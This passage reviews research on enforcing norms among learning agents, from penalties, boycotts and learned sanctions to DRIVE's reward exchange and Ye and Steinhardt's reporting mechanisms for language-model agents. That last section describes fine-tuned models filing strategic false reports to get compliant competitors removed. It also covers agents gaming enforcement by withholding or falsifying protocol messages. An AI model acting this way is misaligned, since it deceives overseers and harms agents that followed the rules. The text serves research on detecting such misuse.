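A regulator can also watch for violations and act only against the agents that seem responsible. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposes such a system for large groups of agents (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). It works in four stages:

1. A tamper-evident log records what each agent does and receives.
2. A detector watches for a lasting rise in a measure such as inequality or overuse.
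3. The system estimates which agents caused the rise.
4. It intervenes against those agents.

The detector keeps a running sum and, at each step, adds the amount by which the measure exceeds its normal level plus a small margin. The sum never falls below zero. Suppose the measure is normally 0.30, the margin is 0.05 and the measure rises to 0.50. The sum then grows by 0.15 per step, so with a threshold of 1.5, the alarm triggers after about ten steps and not after a single unusual one.

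To assign responsibility, the system tests whether earlier events help predict later ones and links them into chains. Each link multiplies a chain's weight by 0.8, so longer chains count for less. If one agent is one link away from a violation and another is two links away, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so they bear 56% and 44% of the responsibility.

The mildest intervention penalises an agent for the next 25 steps, in proportion to its responsibility. If the agent keeps offending, the system applies a "policy patch", which blocks actions that violate the norm. The patch resembles a hard constraint that applies only to selected agents. The system can also weaken the communication links between agents when collusion is suspected.

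Alqithami tested the system in simulations with up to 500 agents, some of which could behave arbitrarily or maliciously. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and requests above a certain size violate the norm. In the other, agents contribute to a common pot, and the norm requires a minimum contribution. The main experiments, with up to 100 agents, cover 324 combinations of settings and 87,480 runs. Compared with agents trained by PPO alone, the full system reduced violations in 96% of the combinations, with a median reduction of 11.9%. The reduction was smaller in larger groups. In the resource game without malicious agents, it was 6.2% with 200 agents and 1.5% with 500.

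### What the penalties contributed

Alqithami also tested parts of the system separately. The table shows the share of executed requests that violated the norm in the resource game with no malicious agents.

| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| With the responsibility-based penalty only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| With the policy patch only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
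| Full system | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Hard limit for all agents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty had no measurable effect, and the patch accounts for the whole reduction. Alqithami acknowledges that patching caused most of the reduction in this game, yet concludes that penalties proportional to responsibility are enough to limit violations. The results do not support that conclusion. The penalty may have failed because it lasts only 25 steps, which leaves an agent little time to learn from it, whereas the patch blocks actions immediately.

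Every agent in these runs, including those trained with PPO alone, lost 0.2 points for each violation, yet most requests in the larger groups still violated the norm. A version of PPO with a Lagrangian penalty did little better, with violation rates of 51.9%, 75.2% and 70.0%.

The claim that the system preserves social welfare is also weaker than it looks, because the welfare figures include the penalties. With ten agents, welfare was 12.896 under PPO alone, 12.918 with the full system and 13.000 with the hard limit. Adding back the 0.2-point penalty for each violation gives 13.000 in all three cases. The same calculation gives 2.6 for every method with 50 agents and 1.3 with 100. The agents received the same total from the resource whether or not they complied, so the reported welfare gain comes only from fewer penalties.

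The distribution of the resource was less equal with the full system than with PPO alone. The Gini index rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with 50 agents, and from 0.159 to 0.167 with 100 agents.

The contribution game is a better test of welfare because complying adds to what the group produces. With ten agents, average violations fell from 19.6% under PPO alone to 16.0% with the full system, and welfare rose from 1.440 to 1.450. A hard limit raised welfare to 1.577. Penalties explain at most half of the difference between PPO and the hard limit, since no agent lost more than 0.35 points for a violation.

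### The smallest sufficient penalty

Alqithami supports the system with a theorem about the long-run share of violations. If λ is the penalty per step, H the number of steps it lasts, α the rate of false alarms and g the most that an adversary can gain per step, the theorem limits this share to

η = αH / (λH − g)

The paper then gives the smallest penalty that achieves a chosen limit η as (g + αH)/(Hη). This does not follow from the bound. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives λH − g = αH/η, and solving for λ gives

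λ = g/H + α/η

The published formula divides g by η as well, which makes the penalty too large because η is less than 1. With g = 1, H = 25, α = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the correct rearrangement gives λ = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, while the published formula gives 0.45. By the theorem's bound, a penalty of 0.45 would limit violations to about 12%, not 20%.

This error alone would only make the penalty more cautious than necessary. The theorem's more serious problem is that it requires λH to exceed g, which compares the penalty over the whole period with the gain from a single step. An adversary that gains 1 point per step for 25 steps gains 25 points, while a penalty of 0.29 per step takes away only 7.25. The proof itself uses 25 points as the adversary's possible gain, so it needs the stronger condition that λ exceeds g.

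Sharing responsibility weakens the penalty further. An agent loses λ times its share of responsibility, so ten equally responsible agents lose only λ/10 each. If each of them still gains g from the violation, the penalty has to be ten times as large to deter them.

### Why the penalty is not potential-based shaping

Alqithami describes the penalty as a form of potential-based shaping, which is added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the same passage, Alqithami writes that the penalty works by making undesirable equilibria "strictly sub-optimal". The two statements cannot both be true, because shaping that preserves the optimum cannot make an optimal policy worse than another.

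In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 points for defecting makes cooperation dominant because a defector never gets the points back. Potential-based shaping would instead add the same amount to a player's total whether it cooperated or defected. Defecting would still gain 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so both players would still defect.

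## What happens when agents penalise one another?

Agents can enforce a norm on one another without a trainer or a central regulator, but the punisher usually loses something by doing so. In the orchard, an agent that aims its time-out beam at a trespasser picks no apples in the meantime. Suppose each of the other eleven agents loses half an apple to a trespass, and the punisher loses one apple by preventing it. The group saves 5.5 apples and loses one, but the punisher saves only half an apple, so it ends up half an apple worse off. Each agent does best if another does the punishing, so selfish agents learn not to use the beam, and trespassing becomes worthwhile again.

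Punishment protects every agent in the group, including those that don't punish, so punishing is itself a social dilemma, known as the second-order problem. The inequity-averse agents in Harvest avoided it because fining a richer neighbour reduced their inequity penalty and so raised their overall reward, but agents rewarded only for their own apples need another reason to punish.

### Fines that go to the punisher

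In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien let agents keep the fines they impose. Agents are paired at random in each round. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and whether to fine cooperation, defection or neither. If it fines the action its partner took, the fine moves from the partner's reward to its own, and if it guesses wrong, it loses nothing.

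In one prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 0.5 points by defecting, whatever the other player does. With a fine of 2 points, pairs of Q-learning agents settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds.

The researchers then tested larger groups in a game where each cooperator puts 1 point into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all agents, so in a group of 64 a cooperator gets back only 2/64, or about 0.03, of the point it put in. Cooperation stayed low and unstable without fines, but with fines it passed 90% in groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents.

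The weakness of this rule is that it rewards an agent for guessing its partner's action, whether or not the action breaks a norm. When two players cooperate and each fines defection, both get 1 point per round. A player that switches to fining cooperation gets 3. Its partner then does better by defecting, which makes fining defection profitable again, and the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player cooperates half the time, and a larger fine does not change that. Schmid and colleagues also found no stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation because the agents explored less and less.

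The same weakness appears in the larger groups. With 64 agents and a fine of 160 points, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and fining defection. About 10 others cooperated but fined cooperation, and about four defected and fined cooperation. A cooperator met a partner that fined it in roughly 22% of rounds. On average, it lost about 36 points per round to fines and gained less than 1 point from the common pot. Had it defected, it would have lost about 124 points per round. These losses do not appear in the group's total return because each fine goes to another agent.

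### Boycotts

The group that proposed diminishing rewards for strong agents later studied what to do about agents whose developers ignore such rules. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that compliant agents boycott the violators. A detector flags violators, and each compliant agent learns from

r′ = r − B × (the average reward of the flagged agents)

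where the designer chooses B. A compliant agent now gains by taking apples that a violator would otherwise have picked.

In the first test, five agents gathered apples under a rule against picking more than three at a time. Four complied and one did not. The table shows the average number of apples per episode.

| Boycott weight B | Each compliant agent | The violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
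| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

When all five agents complied, they averaged 984.7 apples each. The violator still did better than that at B = 0.5, but worse at B = 1.

At B = 1, each compliant agent collected 26.5 fewer apples than it did without a boycott. Compliant agents boycott despite this loss because the trainer writes the boycott into their reward. If a developer can leave that term out and let other agents do the boycotting, the second-order problem returns. Sun and colleagues also compare B to a tax rate, since a high value might leave fewer agents compliant.

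Their method also assumes that most agents comply from the start. In another test, eight of ten agents always complied, and the researchers measured what the other two earned with and without a boycott at B = 2.

| One agent's choice | Other complies, no boycott | Other violates, no boycott | Other complies, boycott | Other violates, boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 728.1 | 677.4 | 728.1 | 683.1 |
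| Violate | 935.0 | 844.2 | 481.0 | 677.8 |

Without the boycott, an agent gets more apples by violating the norm, whether the other agent complies or violates. With the boycott, it gets more by complying in both cases, but only 5.3 apples more if the other agent violates. That margin is less than 1%, so the boycott may no longer deter violations if a third or fourth agent joins in.

### Learning what the group punishes

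A boycott needs a detector that already applies the norm, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the norm from one another's punishments. Each agent can fire a beam that punishes whoever it hits. Whenever one agent has another in range, a public record stores what the first agent observed and whether it fired. Not firing is recorded as approval.

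Each agent trains a classifier on the record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent currently observes. The agent also has a built-in incentive to punish in line with that prediction. This addresses the second-order problem by giving the agent a reason to punish even when punishing earns it no apples.

Suppose agents at first punish one another almost at random, but happen to punish those that neglect a shared task slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the agents punish neglect more often, which makes the pattern in the record clearer. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two games that required collective action, it reduced free-riding and raised the average return per agent.

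Unlike the inequity-averse agents, these agents do not need to know one another's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of cars from competing companies, which could learn local driving customs from a record of when drivers honk at each other. However, the classifier learns what the group punishes, which may differ from what harms the group. The same feedback can therefore spread a useless or harmful norm, and the researchers note that the norms that emerge are not always better than the alternatives.

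Even a pointless norm can help agents learn to enforce useful ones. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) added a "silly rule" to a simulated society, comparable to a dress code with no material purpose. The agents had to learn by trial and error how to follow and enforce rules. The additional rule gave them more practice, so they enforced the important rules more effectively, which could leave the population better off overall.

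In an orchard where trespassing is rare, a ban on blue hats would similarly give agents more chances to learn when to use the beam. Practice makes agents better at punishing but does not reward them for it, so a silly rule cannot solve the second-order problem by itself.

### DRIVE

A fine of fixed size may no longer deter violations once the task rewards in a game grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid this by calculating each adjustment from the agents' current rewards. Their method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), works in three stages after each step of the game:

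1. An agent whose step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The agent that sent the request adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a defector gets 5 points against a cooperator, who gets 0. Suppose this has happened in every round, so the cooperator's average is also 0. The defector sends the number 5, and the cooperator answers with 0 − 5 = −5. The defector's reward becomes 5 − 5 = 0 and the cooperator's becomes 0 + 5 = 5. When both players make the same choice, the differences are zero and the rewards stay the same.

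| One player's choice | Other cooperates, before | Other defects, before | Other cooperates, after | Other defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the exchange, cooperating earns an agent 3 points more than defecting if the other agent cooperates and 4 more if the other defects, so cooperating is the dominant choice. If all the original payoffs were ten times larger, the adjustments would be ten times larger too, so nobody would have to choose a new fine.

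The full reversal depends on the cooperator's average. If the two players had cooperated for a long time before the first defection, that average would be close to 3. The cooperator would then give the defector a negative reward of about 3 − 5 = −2, leaving it with about 3 points, as much as it would have earned by cooperating. The penalty would grow only as the exploitation continued.

More generally, an agent that sends a request and receives none ends up with

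u + (ū − u) = ū

where u is its own reward and ū is the average of its worst-off neighbour. The adjustment therefore depends on doing better than a neighbour, and not on breaking a norm. In the orchard, an agent that picks an apple beside a neighbour with an average of 0.1 apples per step keeps a reward of 0.1, whether it picked the apple in the closed corner or under a tree that anyone may use.

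Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version of Harvest with twelve agents, and a game with coloured coins. In the coin game, an agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin has another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. They ran each method 20 times. With constant rewards, an older method in which agents exchange tokens worth 1 point did about as well as DRIVE, with slightly more cooperation in Harvest and slightly less in the coin game with four agents.

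The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways. Cooperation between the token-exchanging agents fell in all but one combination of game and reward change, sometimes below that of agents that exchanged nothing. Cooperation between DRIVE agents hardly changed under three of the four reward changes. Under the fourth, in which the size of the rewards repeatedly approached zero, it dipped but soon recovered.

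These tests changed all agents' rewards in the same way, and the proof that DRIVE tolerates such changes also assumes that they are the same for every agent. If apples became more valuable to only one agent, its neighbours would penalise it as if it had exploited them.

### Agents that do not follow the protocol

DRIVE needs defectors to report their own gains. The table shows how the payoffs in the two-player game change if one or both players do not take part, again assuming the cooperator's average is 0.

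| Conduct | Defector's reward | Cooperator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | 0 | 5 |
| The defector sends no request | 5 | 0 |
| The cooperator sends no response | 5 | 0 |
| Neither takes part | 5 | 0 |

The cooperator has good reason to respond, since doing so raises its reward from 0 to 5. The defector has as much reason to stay silent, because silence lets it keep 5 points per round, while mutual cooperation would earn it only 3. This counts against Altmann and colleagues' argument that silence brings no stable advantage because the defector gives up the benefits of the exchange. They acknowledge in an appendix that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

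False responses are another problem. Suppose two cooperators each average 3 points, so the correct response to a request is 0. If one of them answers −10 instead, the other loses 10 points despite doing nothing wrong. The dishonest agent gains 10 if it applies the same figure to its own reward.

Larger groups cope better with missing responses. An agent uses only the lowest difference it receives, so one honest neighbour with a low average is enough to penalise a defector that sends requests. If some neighbours do not respond, the penalty may shrink, but it disappears only when none of them responds honestly. A larger group does not help against defectors that send no requests.

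The exchange changes only the numbers the agents learn from, and the agents don't transfer any coins or apples. A developer who wants its agent to collect as much as possible therefore has an incentive to leave DRIVE out, as it would with the boycott.

### Language models that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt studied penalties among agents that may try to misuse them. The agents were language models in three competitive games, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

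- In the marketing game, each agent writes posts for a product. In every round, 64 simulated users each vote for at most one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In the chatbot game, two agents answer the same request, and the one that more simulated users prefer gets 1 point.
- In the fishing game, agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent may take up to 100 per round, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain.

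The researchers adapted the norms from real rules, including Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Agents received the norms in their prompt and could report other agents for violations. A report could get the accused agent removed from the game.

Half of the agents in each group were meant to comply and half were potential violators. Ye and Steinhardt created the violators in four ways. They fine-tuned one version of a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. They created the other three versions with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reports. The four versions and three games made 12 settings.

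These agents' weights stayed fixed during the games, so penalties could change their behaviour only through what was in their context, as with the language models in NormGym. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and a list of removed agents, but not who had reported whom or whose reports were false.

### How agents exploited simple enforcement

The simplest mechanism removed every reported agent. In the marketing and chatbot games, the models fine-tuned on bad data filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, so the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

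False reports can benefit the agents who make them because removing a competitor leaves more votes for the rest. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, they average 4 each. If one is removed, the average rises to about 4.3, whether or not that agent had broken a norm.

In the fishing game, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. Overfishing reduces the stock for everyone, so an agent has a particular interest in removing those that overfish. Ye and Steinhardt interpret the difference between the games as suggesting that the false reports were strategic. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not adapt their reporting to the fishing game, and filed so many false reports there that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

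The first improvement was to have a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, check each report against the accused agent's recent actions and confirm or reject it. This protected many compliant agents, but an agent whose report was rejected could file another. A stricter version, called Backfire, removed any agent whose report the model rejected. This deterred false reports but also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose correct report the model had rejected.

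### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

Ye and Steinhardt's other mechanisms judge an agent by its whole record of reports. Each agent has a reliability score

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed. The score starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, its score counts towards a total for the accused agent, and the checker examines the case once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while an agent with a lower score needs further reports to support its own.

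The mechanisms differ in how they penalise false reports. In RepVote, each false report adds 1. In EscRepVote, the first false report adds k, the second 2k, the third 3k and so on. The main experiments used k = 3. The table shows the score of an agent with four confirmed reports.

| False reports | RepVote (adds 1 each time) | Adds 3 each time | EscRepVote (adds 3, 6, 9, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
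| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

After three false reports under EscRepVote, it takes three reports from agents this unreliable to start a single check.

Escalation matters most for agents that hide false reports among accurate ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or higher. It can include 100 false reports under RepVote and 42 if each false report carries a fixed penalty of 3, but only 9 under EscRepVote. If a fixed share of an agent's reports is false, however small, its score under EscRepVote eventually falls towards zero.

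The last result also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. If the checker rejects 5% of an agent's reports, the agent's score is about 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000. The games lasted 15 rounds, so they were unlikely to reveal this problem. A platform that runs for years would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

### Which mechanism removed the right agents?

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed during a game with the share of compliant agents it removed. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives each mechanism's average score over eight runs with the fine-tuned agents, followed by its lowest score in any of the 12 settings.

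| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and was the safest choice when the kind of violator was unknown. In eight settings, it also took the checker less work than checking every report. Backfire did best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged misuse of the reports. Such agents file many false reports, which gets them removed. In the chatbot game with fine-tuned agents, however, Backfire did worse than random removal.

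These scores show which agents each mechanism removed, but not whether any agent began to follow the norms because of the penalties. An agent could not observe its own reliability score. EscRepVote worked by reducing the influence of unreliable reporters, which doesn't require them to learn anything.

### Testing the penalty factor

The factor k resembles a penalty weight, but it reduces an agent's reliability score without changing its reward. Ye and Steinhardt compared k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine of the settings, with four runs each. The table's averages across these nine settings are calculated from their results.

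| Factor k | Settings where it did best | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.86 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.02 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.53 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.04 | 1.45 |

A factor of 3 was best in six of the nine settings, and a factor of 1 was best in none. The average was highest at k = 5, but this was because of two unusually high scores, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to chance differences between runs.

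Several advantages of k = 3 over k = 1 may also be due to chance. In the marketing game with agents whose prompts hinted at misuse, k = 3 scored 2.56 and k = 1 scored 2.50. In the same game with fine-tuned agents, k = 3 scored 3.40 in this test but 2.76 in the main experiment, so the choice of runs alone can change a score by more than that 0.06 gap. The results support k = 3 as a sensible default but are too noisy to show that it is the best value.

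Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the penalty for a false report must exceed the reward for an accurate one. The test does not establish this, because the penalty escalates even at k = 1, where the second false report adds 2 and the third adds 3. They also did not run a version that adds 3 each time, so the experiments do not show how much of EscRepVote's advantage over RepVote comes from the larger penalties and how much from the escalation.

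### What peer penalties add, and where they fail

Peer penalties can affect agents whose own trainers have no reason to penalise them, such as the cars in the previous section that overtake recklessly. Removing an agent from the environment also works when its policy is frozen, so that a norm penalty in the reward cannot change it. The agent does not improve, but it can no longer do harm there.

These advantages depend on whom the other agents punish. Fining compliant agents weakens the incentive to comply, just as a detector's false alarms do. Unlike a detector, an agent can gain from imposing these fines.

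Agents can profit from penalising others who have followed the norm, and a larger penalty may increase that profit. If the punisher keeps the fine, raising it from 4 apples to 8 also doubles what an agent earns by fining a compliant neighbour. Agents in the marketing game can similarly gain from the removal of a compliant agent, because those who remain share its votes.

Penalising false accusations reduces this incentive but requires deciding which accusations are false. A central language model makes that decision in all of Ye and Steinhardt's improved mechanisms. Peer reports help the model decide where to look, but the mechanism still needs a detector that the competing agents do not control.
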